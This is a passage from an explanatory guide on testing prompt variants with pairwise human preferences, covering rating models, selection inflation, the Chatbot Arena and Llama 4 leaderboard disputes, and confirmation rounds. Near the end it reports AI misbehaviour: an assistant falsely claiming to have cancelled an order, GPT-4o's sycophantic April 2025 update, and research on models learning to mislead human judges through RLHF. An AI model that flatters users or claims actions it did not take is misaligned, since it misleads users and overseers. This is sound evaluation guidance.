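With five new prompts, the shop can compare each one with the current prompt (a shared baseline) or compare all six prompts with each other. A shared baseline needs five pairings, so 1,500 decisive judgments give 300 per pairing. Comparing all six with each other needs 15 pairings, which reduces that to 100.

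When the prompts are close in quality, using 1,500 judgments to compare all pairs is at least as informative as comparing each new prompt only with a shared baseline. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, both designs estimate a new prompt's win rate against the baseline with a standard error of about 2.9 points. For the difference between two new prompts, the standard error is about 4.1 points with a shared baseline and 2.9 with all pairs, because the all-pairs design also compares the new prompts directly.

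A shared baseline is still better for a first screening. It shows, without relying on a model, whether each new prompt improves on the current one, and the team can add a sixth prompt later without rerunning the others. Comparing all pairs is better once two or three good prompts remain.

Scores against a shared baseline can also mislead if the team reads them carelessly. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* compares a base model with two improved ones. The first learned from curated example answers, and the second had additional training on pairs of better and worse answers. Here are their results against the base model, as shares of all judgments:

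| | Wins | Losses | Ties | Both fail | Win rate without ties and "both fail" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers only | 51.3% | 14.4% | 19.8% | 14.4% | 78.1% |
| With additional training | 45.8% | 12.7% | 22.8% | 18.8% | 78.3% |

The additional training seems to have lowered the win rate by 5.5 points, but the last column shows no difference. In a direct comparison, reviewers preferred the model with additional training slightly more often, but the result was not conclusive. The higher "both fail" rate is still a concern, and the researchers suspect that the additional training made answers to some prompts worse, which a single ranking would hide.

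#### From win rates to ratings

The Bradley-Terry model turns pairwise results into one rating per variant. Ratings usually appear on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If *s* is a variant's strength, its rating *R* is 400 × log₁₀(*s*), and

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

If model A wins 60% of its comparisons with model B, its odds of winning are 1.5 to 1, which corresponds to a lead of about 70 Elo points (400 × log₁₀(1.5)). A 10-point lead corresponds to a win rate of only 51.4%, so small gaps on a leaderboard mean very little to a user.

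With three or more variants, the results rarely fit together exactly. Suppose prompt A beats the current prompt in 60 of 100 decisive comparisons, B beats A in 60 of 100, and B beats the current prompt in 63 of 100. The first two results put B 140 points ahead of the current prompt, and the third puts it 92 points ahead. Fitting the rating model gives a compromise, with the current prompt at 0, A at 55 and B at 109. These ratings predict win rates of 58%, 58% and 65%, all within 2 percentage points of the observed rates, so the model describes the results well. The team should always compare predicted and observed win rates, because the fitting procedure produces ratings even when the model describes the results badly.

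#### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

A circle like this may be pure chance. If three prompts are equally good and every comparison has a winner, a circle will appear one time in four.

It can also be real. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a paper on the theory of learning from preferences, explains that circles arise when different qualities decide different comparisons. They can also arise when every reviewer is perfectly consistent. Suppose the shop tries a short, a warm and a thorough prompt on three equally large groups of reviewers:

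| Group | Likes best | Second | Likes least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short | Warm | Thorough |
| 2 | Warm | Thorough | Short |
| 3 | Thorough | Short | Warm |

The short prompt beats the warm one with reviewer groups 1 and 3, the warm prompt beats the thorough one with groups 1 and 2, and the thorough prompt beats the short one with groups 2 and 3. In each pairing, the winner is preferred in 67% of comparisons. A Bradley-Terry fit gives all three prompts the same rating, as if reviewers had no preference.

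This can mislead a team that replaces its baseline after every win. If the team starts with the thorough prompt, it will adopt the warm one, then the short one, and then the thorough one again, so three clear wins in a row will have returned it to its original prompt.

Model judges can make circular choices too. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether noise could explain such choices in language models, but didn't test people. Suppose each option had a single underlying quality and all inconsistency were noise. If A usually beat B and B usually beat C, then A should beat C at least as often as A beat B and at least as often as B beat C. For every model and dataset, the choices violated this rule more than noise could explain, even after the researchers controlled for the order of the options.

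The shop should first repeat the three comparisons on other messages. If the preferences are still circular, splitting the results by reviewer group and message category may show why. The assistant could then give thorough answers to new customers and short ones to regular customers. If no such split makes sense, the shop can't pick a best prompt from preferences alone. It needs another reason to choose, such as cost or the number of wrong refund dates, and should keep the current prompt if it has none.

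### Dropping weak variants early

*Dueling-bandit* methods concentrate the comparisons on variants that could still win. After each batch of judgments, a program works out which win rates are still plausible for every pair. A variant that has clearly lost to several others can't come first even if all its uncertain results go well, so the program stops testing it. The next batch compares the remaining contenders with opponents that might beat them. The goal is to find a variant that beats every other one, called a *Condorcet winner*. If there is none, the program looks for the variant that beats the most others, called a *Copeland winner*. This rule can't separate three variants that beat each other in a circle, because each beats exactly one.

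*LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) used such a method to choose among 50 prompts, with a model judging 50 duels per round. It found good prompts faster than random pairing on all four types of question tested. But the method can't correct for a poor judge. On a geometry task where the judge did only slightly better than chance, the prompt it ranked first stayed around sixth to eighth out of 20 in actual accuracy. If human reviewers like long replies, the method would presumably settle quickly on the prompt that produces the longest ones.

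A team without such a program can do something similar by hand. It can give every variant 50 comparisons with the baseline, drop the worse half, and use the remaining judgments on the better half.

### From written reasons to fixed tests

The team needs to know why reviewers preferred an output before it can decide what to write in the next prompt. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a form that 16 people used to compare research reports. For each pair, they had to choose one report and give a short "dominant reason", for example that it covered two more of the questions asked. Writing one sentence per pair takes little work, and the reasons are much easier to sort than a page of comments.

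*AI Evals*, a guide for developers on hamel.dev, recommends turning such notes into tests. An expert first reads at least 30 records of the system at work and notes anything wrong in their own words. The team groups the notes into named failure types and counts them, then continues to about 100 records or until new ones stop revealing new failures. A program checks for failures that a rule can identify, and a model judge checks for those that require judgment, once the team has tested it on 100 to 200 examples labelled by an expert. The team also keeps a fixed set of messages that caused failures and runs the system on them after every change. Developers call these *regression tests* because they show whether an old fault has come back.

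At the shop, the notes might be "says five days, should be up to 14", "where did it get Friday from?" and "promises refund too early". All three describe the failure type "invented refund date", which a program can detect by flagging any reply about refunds that gives a date or number of days that isn't in the policy. A failure type like "cold to an upset customer" needs a person or a well-tested model judge to detect it.

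Kumaresan and colleagues followed these steps and also trained on the failures. They found four types of failure that their overall scores had not revealed, including wrong claims about who made the model and replies to people in distress that gave no helpline number. They wrote new training examples for each type and used a program to reject any crisis reply that didn't give the number near the beginning. On ten test messages from people in distress, the number of replies that included the helpline rose from zero to seven between the second and fourth rounds of training.

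They note that these results come from items they had trained against. On 50 everyday messages not used in training, they detected no difference in quality. A regression test can show whether a particular fault is gone. After 47 training examples about an employee who wants to turn off the security logs on an office laptop, for example, the model still explained how to do it. The test can't show that the assistant has improved in general, so the team still needs comparisons on ordinary messages.

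#### Reading thousands of pairs with LLM Comparator

Reading every reason stops being practical when a comparison has thousands of pairs. Kahng and colleagues built LLM Comparator to replace the spreadsheets that developers at Google had been using for this. The tool shows a table with one prompt per row, the two outputs next to each other with their shared words highlighted, and the score. Beside the table, several panels summarise all the pairs:

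- the win rate for each category of prompt, with 95% intervals
- the most common reasons for preferring either model, such as "is more concise", with counts for each side
- phrases that one model uses far more than the other
- the results of small tests that the user writes, such as whether an output contains a bulleted list

Selecting an item in a panel filters the table, so the user can read the outputs behind a number. In one scenario based on real use, a researcher trains a model on completely new data and gets a win rate of 45%. The category panel shows that the model does badly on poetry, and the tests show that it writes more bulleted lists. The data team then finds that the training set has very few poems and many lists.

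Some users kept lists of unwanted patterns to search for, such as "I'm sorry" or too much bold type. In a survey of 26 users, nearly half said they often looked for known faults. The reasons shown in the tool come from model judges, which can be wrong, so one user hid the scores and guessed them before looking. The same layout would work with reasons from people.

### One round at the shop

Suppose the shop now uses the 300-word prompt as its baseline. This prompt lost 80 pairs in the last comparison, and the team groups those losses by the reason reviewers gave. In 26 pairs, the reply invented a refund date. In 19, it didn't tell the customer what to do next, and in 12 it sounded cold. The reasons for the other 23 losses have nothing in common.

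The team makes five variants:

- A tells the assistant to take refund periods only from the policy page.
- B tells it to end with the customer's next step.
- C contains both of these lines.
- D tells it to begin by acknowledging the customer's problem.
- E keeps the old prompt but lowers the randomness of the wording, in the hope of fewer invented dates.

A program first generates five replies to each of 40 messages about refunds for each version and counts the invented dates. It finds 22 in the baseline's 200 replies, 2 in A's, 3 in C's and 20 in E's. Because E's lower randomness barely reduced the count, the team drops E before anyone judges its replies.

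Reviewers then compare the other four variants with the baseline on 60 development prompts each. Nobody involved in writing the variants takes part.

| Variant | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 16 | 20 | 60% |
| B | 21 | 19 | 20 | 53% |
| C | 27 | 15 | 18 | 64% |
| D | 14 | 28 | 18 | 33% |

With about 40 decisive judgments per variant, these figures are only precise enough for a rough sort. The team drops D, which is clearly not worth keeping. B could be better than it looks, but C contains the same line, so the team drops B too and keeps A and C.

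In the second stage, reviewers compare each pair from A, C and the baseline on all 200 development prompts. The team excludes the earlier judgments because it kept A and C for doing well in them.

| Pairing | Wins for the first | Wins for the second | Ties | First one's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and baseline | 82 | 63 | 55 | 57% |
| C and baseline | 88 | 62 | 50 | 59% |
| C and A | 61 | 66 | 73 | 48% |

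The preferences don't form a cycle, and a Bradley-Terry fit puts A 55 Elo points above the baseline and C 52. Weighting the message categories by their share of the log would change these numbers but, in this example, not the order. Reviewers show no clear preference between A and C, so B's line about the next step seems to add little. The team had agreed beforehand to choose the simpler prompt in such a case, so it chooses A.

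A's lead over the baseline isn't conclusive by itself, since a fair coin would often produce 82 wins in 145. But A also cut invented refund dates from 11% of replies to 1%, which was the fault it was meant to fix. So the team sends A to the confirmation round, on the 200 messages the team hasn't used yet. It also adds the refund messages that the old prompt got wrong to its regression tests.

The round took 840 comparisons, or about 14 hours of reviewing. Before finishing, one developer read the pairs that D lost. Reviewers found it silly that the assistant expressed sympathy to people asking about opening hours. But on complaints, D won 8 of 11 decisive comparisons. Eleven judgments prove nothing, particularly when someone went looking for a favorable result, but "acknowledge the problem, only in complaints" is a good first variant for the next round.

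## Avoiding overfitting to the prompts and reviewers

The shop's variant A won 57% of its decisive comparisons, but it will probably do a little worse with real customers. The team kept A because it scored well on 200 messages with ten reviewers, and some of that success may not carry over to other messages or people. This is *overfitting*, and it can happen in three ways when a team repeatedly chooses between variants. A variant can win by chance, since a reviewer who hesitates between two replies could pick either. It can also win because it suits the development prompts or the panel's tastes.

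Collecting new votes is enough to show whether a variant scored well by luck. But a variant that suits the particular prompts or reviewers will keep winning until the team changes those prompts or reviewers.

### How much luck goes into the best score

Suppose the team tries ten variants that are all as good as the baseline and collects 100 independent decisive judgments for each. Each win rate has a standard error of 5 points. The highest of the ten will be, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the true 50%, so the team should expect its "best" variant to win about 57.7% of its comparisons. A single variant has a 2.8% chance of reaching 60%, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9716¹⁰, or about 25%.

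| Equal variants tried | Expected best win rate, 100 judgments each | Chance that one reaches 60% | Expected best win rate, 400 judgments each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52.8% | 6% | 51.4% |
| 5 | 55.8% | 13% | 52.9% |
| 10 | 57.7% | 25% | 53.8% |
| 20 | 59.3% | 44% | 54.7% |
| 50 | 61.2% | 76% | 55.6% |

*Selection inflation* is the amount by which the best observed score overstates the chosen variant's true quality. Here, the chosen variant's entire lead is selection inflation, because no variant is actually better.

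Real variants differ somewhat. Let their true win rates vary around 50% with a standard deviation τ of 3 points, while the sampling error σ is still 5 points. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of √(3² + 5²) = 5.8 points, and the best of ten looks about 9 points better than the baseline. To estimate how much of that is real, the team can pull the score back towards the average of all the variants:

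estimated true win rate = average + τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (observed win rate − average)

On average, only 9/34 (about 26%) of a variant's observed lead over 50% is real, so a variant that wins 59% of its comparisons has an expected true win rate of about 52.4%.

The team can estimate τ² by subtracting σ² from the variance of the observed scores, but this estimate is unreliable with few variants. When the shop compared A, B, C and D with the baseline on 60 prompts, the scores were 60%, 53%, 64% and 33%, and the formula turns C's 64% into about 60%. But most of the spread comes from D's low score. Without D, the other three scores vary less than chance alone would produce, so the best estimate for each is their average, 59%.

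Reiter (2025) compares publishing the luckiest variant's score to running an experiment with 1,000 random seeds and reporting only the best result, and calls such a score "not meaningful". That is right about the score, but if all ten variants had the same number of judgments and cost the same to run, the one with the highest score is still the best choice, though the team shouldn't expect it to win 59% again.

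### The dispute over private testing on Chatbot Arena

Selection inflation was publicly debated in 2025. For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues, including researchers from Cohere, collected about 5,900 Chatbot Arena battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They identified 27 unreleased variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. A company could test many variants and publish only the score of the one it released.

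To test how much a developer can gain by publishing only its best score, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model to Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly replied that the 95% intervals, about 20 points either way, overlap. With intervals that wide, identical models would score at least 17 points apart about one time in four. But a developer who publishes the higher of two such scores still gains a few points on average without improving the model. The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, a gap that is harder to explain by chance.

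The sides also disagreed about the simulated gain from private testing. A preprint of the paper gives it as about 100 points with ten variants in one place, and about 50 points with 20 variants in two others. The 50-point figure fits the formula in the preprint's appendix if the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of about 20. The later conference abstract and slides give neither figure. Arena's own simulation found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

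Most of the difference arises because the simulated variants differed in quality, so the gain included the benefit of finding a better model. Arena objects in *Feedback on Figure 7* that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job, and that only the part of the gain due to chance is bias. If the variants are assumed to be identical, the preprint's formula gives about 18 points for 50 tests, which isn't far from Arena's 11.

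Arena's distinction is right for a developer choosing what to ship, because the aim is to find a better variant. Readers of a leaderboard, however, are concerned about selective reporting. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, objected that Arena's first response ignored the incentive to submit dozens of models and publish only the best score.

Arena also pointed out that new votes keep arriving after a model's release, so the effect of luck on its score fades. If the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, Arena promised to mark the score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. The shop has no continuing supply of votes, and its samples are much smaller. With 100 decisive judgments instead of 3,000, the standard error is about 35 rating points instead of 6, so the top scorer among ten equally good variants would score about 54 points too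 high by chance.

### Fitting the prompts

A team can overfit to its prompts even if every vote is reliable. Suppose a variant and the baseline each win 75 of 150 decisive comparisons. The developer reads the variant's 75 losses, picks 15, and adds a line to the variant's prompt for each. One line covers a broken lamp bought in a sale, and another covers a parcel left with a neighbour who has moved away. All 15 replies now win, and the variant's win rate rises to 60%. If the panel judged the same pairs again, the win rate would still be 60%. On new messages, which rarely involve any of those 15 situations, the variant still wins only 50%.

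A line overfits if it helps only a few customers. "Take refund periods only from the policy page" also came from reading individual losses, but it applies to every refund question. A developer can check how widely a new line applies by searching the log for messages it would affect.

Training makes the same problem possible on a larger scale. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on three mixes of data that differed only in the share that came from Arena:

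| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Arena-Hard is a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's visitors, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The researchers concluded that the gains were specific to Arena. But a model judge, GPT-4o, chose the winners, so the experiment doesn't show that human voters would have preferred the trained models. Arena raised the same objection.

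MMLU is also a poor control. Training on chat examples could make a model a better chat assistant in general without teaching it new facts, so its MMLU score wouldn't rise. To separate general improvement from overfitting, people would have to compare the same models on chat prompts from another source. The experiment does show that training on data from a test's own source can more than double the score on that test.

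New prompts may also repeat old ones. Of the Arena prompts that the researchers saw in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Near-copies of development prompts in the confirmation round can hide overfitting, so the team should calculate the win rate without them as well as the overall win rate. The overall rate is still useful because customers also repeat questions, and a shop should want its assistant to answer common ones well.

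### Fitting the reviewers

Suppose three of the shop's ten reviewers hate exclamation marks and say so in notes next to their choices. The developer bans exclamation marks, and those three now prefer the new replies 90% of the time, while the other seven are still split evenly. The panel's win rate is 62%. If only one customer in 20 feels the same way as those three, the win rate among customers is 52%. Testing on new messages wouldn't reveal the problem, because the same three people would keep choosing replies without exclamation marks.

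The Llama 4 release shows how much a model's ranking can depend on tuning for a particular audience. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (5 April 2025) introduced Maverick, which soon ranked second on Arena's leaderboard. But the announcement attributed the score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version", not the released model. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Willison first assumed the two were the same, then added a correction.

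Within three days of the release, Arena had said that Meta should have made it clearer that the version of Maverick on Arena's site was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of that model's battles, added the released version to the site and announced a change to its policies. A Meta spokesperson said the company experiments with "all types of custom variants", according to a press report in the AI Incident Database.

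The released model ranked below older ones such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AiNews reports. Users noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers of the leaderboard version, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The emoji alone probably didn't win many votes, since emoji were only weakly associated with winning on Compar:IA. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that Llama 4's results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, The Decoder reports.

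Luck is an unlikely explanation for such a large drop. Arena's visitors probably did like the experimental version, and new votes from the same kind of visitor would have confirmed it. But developers couldn't have learned much from those votes about the different model Meta released. The shop can make this mistake on a small scale by testing a prompt with one model and then shipping it with a cheaper one.

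### Reused test sets in theory

Machine learning researchers have studied a similar problem with *test sets*, the examples developers keep out of training and use to measure accuracy. If a developer keeps changing the model in response to its score, the changes gradually come to fit the test set.

In 2015 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues used pure noise to show that reusing a test set can inflate scores. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 random variables and a label chosen by coin flip, so no method could be expected to predict more than 50% of the labels on new examples. They then kept the variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets. A classifier built from 500 of these variables scored 63% on the test set.

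Their solution, the *reusable holdout*, is a program that controls which test results the developer sees. For each new model, it compares the training score with the test score. If the two are close, it shows only the training score, which the developer already knew. If they differ by more than a threshold, it shows the test score with random noise added. The developer learns something new about the test set only when the model has started to overfit, and the program limits how many times it will show a test score.

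In the same year, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a simpler rule for competitions, called the Ladder. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by more than a set amount. Otherwise it shows the previous best again. Competitors therefore can't make small random changes and keep the ones that raise the score slightly, because the leaderboard doesn't show those gains.

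The Ladder keeps the error in the best score to roughly (ln(*kn*) / *n*)^(1/3), where *n* is the number of test examples and *k* is the number of submissions. This bound grows very slowly with *k*, but for 200 prompts and 50 variants it is 0.36, or 36 percentage points, before any constant factor, which is too loose to be useful to the shop.

Human comparison also differs from a test set in ways that the theory doesn't cover. Reviewers vote afresh on each new variant, so a lucky vote for one doesn't help the next, whereas a test set's fixed answer key has the same chance quirks for every model. But the shop's developer reads whole pairs of replies and the reviewers' reasons for choosing between them, while a competitor on a leaderboard sees only one number. The extra detail helps the developer find faults, but it makes it just as easy to overfit by writing a separate line for each of the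 15 messages. Reviewers also get bored or learn to recognise the assistant's style, while a test set stays the same however often someone uses it.

In practice, reusing a test set has sometimes done less harm than the theory allows. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. Models scored lower on the new images but ranked in nearly the same order, so researchers had mostly been choosing models that really were better. But those benchmarks had 10,000 and 50,000 test images, and a 200-message set is much easier to overfit.

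The Ladder's rule is still worth using. The shop can replace its baseline only when a variant leads by at least a set amount, such as 5 points, and otherwise record "no improvement" without ranking the near misses. This keeps the shop from repeatedly changing the prompt because of tiny leads that are mostly chance.

### Keeping count of what the team tried

Readers can't judge a best score without knowing how many variants the team tried. The team should log every variant, including those it dropped after reading ten replies. Each entry should record the exact prompt and model version, the messages and reviewers, the wins, losses and ties, and the reason for the next change. The team can then report the result as "58%, the best of 14 variants", so readers know to treat it with caution.

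The simplest way to correct for testing several variants is to divide the significance threshold by the number of variants. A single variant with 100 decisive judgments needs 61 wins to pass a two-sided 5% test. With ten variants, each has to pass at 0.5%, which takes 65 wins. This correction is too strict when the variants are similar, because they tend to win on the same messages. For example, if their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the expected win rate of the best of ten equal variants falls from 57.7% to 55.4%.

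*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how many variants a developer could have tried in private before a published lead stopped being convincing. Yang and Chen find that the best of 27 related variants must meet the same threshold as the best of 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar the 27 are. With 100 judgments and a one-sided 5% test, a single variant would need a win rate of about 58%, and the best of the 27 would need 62% to 64%.

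They also checked 394 leads between neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by benchmark scores rather than votes. Only three passed a test that assumed the developer had tried a single model, and one of those was no longer convincing if the developer had tried three or more. So hidden variants were a secondary problem there, since most leads were too small to pass even if the developer had tried only one model.

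The shop can't rely on such a correction alone, because it depends on the correlation between variants, which is hard to estimate even with full data. For one family of models, Yang and Chen got 0.46, 0.90 or 0.92, depending on how they measured it. Their guarantee also excludes variants that a developer wrote after seeing earlier results, which is how developers write most prompts.

It also helps to limit how often the team uses the same prompts and reviewers. The shop might use one set of development prompts for at most 20 variants and then draw new ones from the log. If the longest-serving third of the panel leaves after each round, nobody stays for more than three rounds. These numbers are arbitrary, but choosing them in advance keeps the team from asking an agreeable panel for one more round.

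Setting a target in advance helps for the same reason. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) advises researchers to decide before they start how closely a model's labels must agree with expert labels, and to stop improving the prompt once they reach that level. It also requires that the expert-labelled texts used for the final evaluation never appear as examples in the prompt. The shop could break that rule by accident if someone pasted a reserved customer message into the system prompt as an example.

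### The confirmation round

A *confirmation round* is a final comparison that tests the chosen variant on new prompts and, if possible, with new reviewers. Because these prompts and votes had no influence on the choice, the round works no matter how many variants the team tried or how the team found the winner. It needs no correction for the earlier tries as long as only one variant enters.

Measuring the chosen variant's lead in a separate round leaves fewer judgments for choosing, but the loss is small. Suppose a team has 1,000 decisive judgments for comparing ten variants with a baseline, and the variants' true win rates have a standard deviation of 3 points. If the team uses all the judgments for choosing, each variant gets 100, and the chosen one is on average 2.4 points better than the baseline, but the team has no trustworthy estimate of that lead. If each variant gets 70, the chosen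 one is on average 2.1 points better, and the team has 300 judgments left to measure the lead with a standard error of 2.9 points.

For variant A, the shop's team freezes the prompt and the model version and generates replies to the 200 reserved messages. People who haven't judged any earlier variant compare these replies with the baseline's. A's main benefit is that it makes up fewer refund dates, so the team only needs to know that reviewers don't like its replies much less than the baseline's. Before the comparison, the team decides to ship A if the lower end of the 95% interval for its win rate is at least 45%.

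A wins 79 comparisons, loses 66 and ties 55. Its win rate, excluding ties, is 54.5%, with an interval from 46% to 63%. A therefore passes, though it would have failed with 77 wins. The drop from 57% is not worrying, because a variant picked for its high score will usually score lower the next time. The team should report 54.5% as its estimate and keep the 57% only in the log.

The round also uses up the reserved messages. If A had failed and the developer had read the pairs it lost to improve it, those messages would have become development prompts, and the next version would have needed new ones. Retrying with different variants until one passes reintroduces selection inflation. If each worthless variant has a 2.5% chance of passing, there is a 12% chance that at least one will pass in five attempts.

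### Old and new prompts, old and new reviewers

Suppose the shop continues for several months with fresh development prompts, again holding back a random half of the messages. After 40 more variants, the best one wins 62% on the development prompts but only 54% in its confirmation round, which used both new messages and new reviewers. The team can't tell from these two numbers what went wrong.

It can find out by comparing the variant with the same baseline in four ways, using the old and new prompts with both the old and new reviewers. The old prompts with the old reviewers need new votes too, because the original 62% may have been luck. The team should generate new replies as well, so that the old reviewers can't simply repeat choices they remember. The table shows the win rates that different causes would produce if there were no noise:

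| Old prompts, old reviewers | Old prompts, new reviewers | New prompts, old reviewers | New prompts, new reviewers | What produced the original 62% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 54% | 54% | 54% | Luck in the votes |
| 62% | 62% | 54% | 54% | Overfitting to the prompts |
| 62% | 54% | 62% | 54% | Overfitting to the reviewers |
| 62% | 58% | 58% | 54% | Some of both |

Suppose the win rate on the old prompts is 61% with the old reviewers and 60% with the new ones, and on the new prompts it is 53% and 52%. Changing the prompts lowers the average win rate by 8 points, from 60.5% to 52.5%, while changing the reviewers lowers it by only 1 point, from 57% to 56%, which suggests overfitting to the prompts.

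With 100 independent decisive judgments in each of the four comparisons, however, both differences have a standard error of 5 points, so even the 8-point difference could be due to chance. Detecting a true 8-point difference with 80% probability requires about 306 decisive judgments per comparison, or 1,225 in all. If a quarter of ratings are ties and each rating takes a minute, that is about 27 hours of work. A check with 100 decisive judgments per comparison takes about nine hours but can reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more. The full check is worth running only occasionally, for example when scores on the development prompts keep rising but results in confirmation rounds keep falling short.

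For the comparison to be fair, the old and new sets must differ only in whether the team has used them before. If the new messages all came from December, they would include more questions about whether a present will arrive in time, so the team splits one set of messages at random. The new panel should have the same mix of office and returns staff as the old one, since those groups choose differently anyway.

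If the problem is the prompts, the developer can remove the lines that help with only one or two messages and see whether the win rate on new messages changes. If the problem is the reviewers, the team should check their written reasons to find demands that only a few people made, such as the ban on exclamation marks, and ask a new panel to compare replies that meet those demands with replies that don't. If the original lead was luck, the next round should test fewer variants and collect more judgments for each.

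## Checking what a preference cannot show before release

Suppose a customer asks a shop's assistant to cancel an order, but the assistant has no access to the order system. The new variant replies, "Done! I've cancelled it, and you'll have your money back this week." The baseline replies, "I can't cancel orders from this chat, but you can do it under 'My orders' until 6 pm." Reviewers who see only the replies will prefer the first, even though the order hasn't been cancelled and the parcel will still arrive. The team will get the same result even if it asks a thousand reviewers, hides which version is new and keeps replacing the panel.

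Reviewers can't detect some faults by comparing two replies. Larger samples reduce the effect of chance, and blinding keeps people from favouring their own work, but neither gives reviewers the missing information. The same problem arises when harm builds up over weeks of use, or when reviewers see an agent's report but not the commands it ran. The team has to look for such faults in other ways.

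### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, which OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it went too far to please users. It flattered them and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how it passed the company's checks.

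The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One used ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra reward in training. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users sometimes favour agreeable answers when they click.

Tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good. OpenAI then A/B tested the model with a small number of users, measuring thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. These users seemed to like it. According to the Khaleej Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, they were also more likely to come back every day.

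OpenAI also has experienced staff chat with each new model before launch. Some of them said that this one "felt" slightly off. By OpenAI's account, they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy before but had no release test for it. (The Decoder writes that the team did call the model too "sycophantic". If so, the company overruled a specific warning rather than a vague one.)

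OpenAI launched the model because users had responded well. By Sunday, two days after the rollout, it was clear that something was wrong. The company changed the system prompt that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The combined preferences of many users supported the wrong decision here, while unstructured testing by a few experts gave a correct warning, though a vague one by OpenAI's account. A larger A/B test would probably have repeated the mistake, since users in the first one seemed to like the answers. OpenAI gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how large the lead was. The test also wasn't independent of the training. If a company trains a model on thumbs-up clicks and then evaluates it by counting them, a good result mostly shows that the training worked.

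Who judges the replies may also matter. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) quotes John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the person who wrote the prompt also chooses the better answer. A customer who writes "Your courier is obviously a thief" may enjoy a reply that agrees, while a colleague at the shop would dislike it. But the colleague knows less about what the customer needed, so the shop should collect both judgments and review the conversations where they differ.

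OpenAI said afterwards that it would start treating hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results are good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

### How far to trust a feeling that something is off

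This warning became famous because it was right, so it is weak evidence that a team should always act on testers' warnings. There is no good count of false alarms, because companies have little reason to write about a model that testers disliked and users were happy with.

Expert testers probably raise many false alarms when they report that a model feels odd. Lambert says that models with an odd feel are common and that it can be very hard to work out what is wrong with them. Testers usually know which model is new, and the loudspeaker experiments showed how much such knowledge can influence experienced people. A tester who has used one version for months may also dislike any change in tone, including one that customers would welcome.

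Lambert also quotes Jeff Bezos's rule that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right. Whether that holds depends on how common serious faults are. Suppose 10 of every 100 releases have a serious hidden fault, and testers feel uneasy about 70% of the faulty releases and 30% of the good ones:

| | Testers feel uneasy | Testers feel fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious hidden fault | 7 | 3 | 10 |
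| No serious fault | 27 | 63 | 90 |

With these invented numbers, only 7 of the 34 warnings (21%) are correct. But a warning still raises the estimated risk from 10% to 21%, while the absence of one lowers it to about 5%. A warning like this justifies spending a few days investigating, but it is a poor reason to cancel a release.

When a tester feels that something is wrong with a new version, the team should turn that feeling into something it can count. For example, a tester who says a shop's assistant "feels slimy" can pick out the five conversations that felt worst. If the assistant sides with an angry customer's accusation in four of them, the team writes 30 new messages containing accusations and runs both the old and new versions on them. If the new version agrees with 14 of the accusations and the old one with 3, the tester was right, and the team now has a test for the fault. If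 both agree with 3, the team can try one more explanation and then stop.

### Wrong answers that people approve

Users can in principle recognise flattery, but false facts are harder to catch, particularly in the long, confident answers that reviewers tend to like. Training on people's approval could make this worse, because a model can also earn approval with answers that only seem right.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), tested this on two tasks with small models of the time. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers trained the models with rewards meant to imitate human approval, then had people judge outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which.

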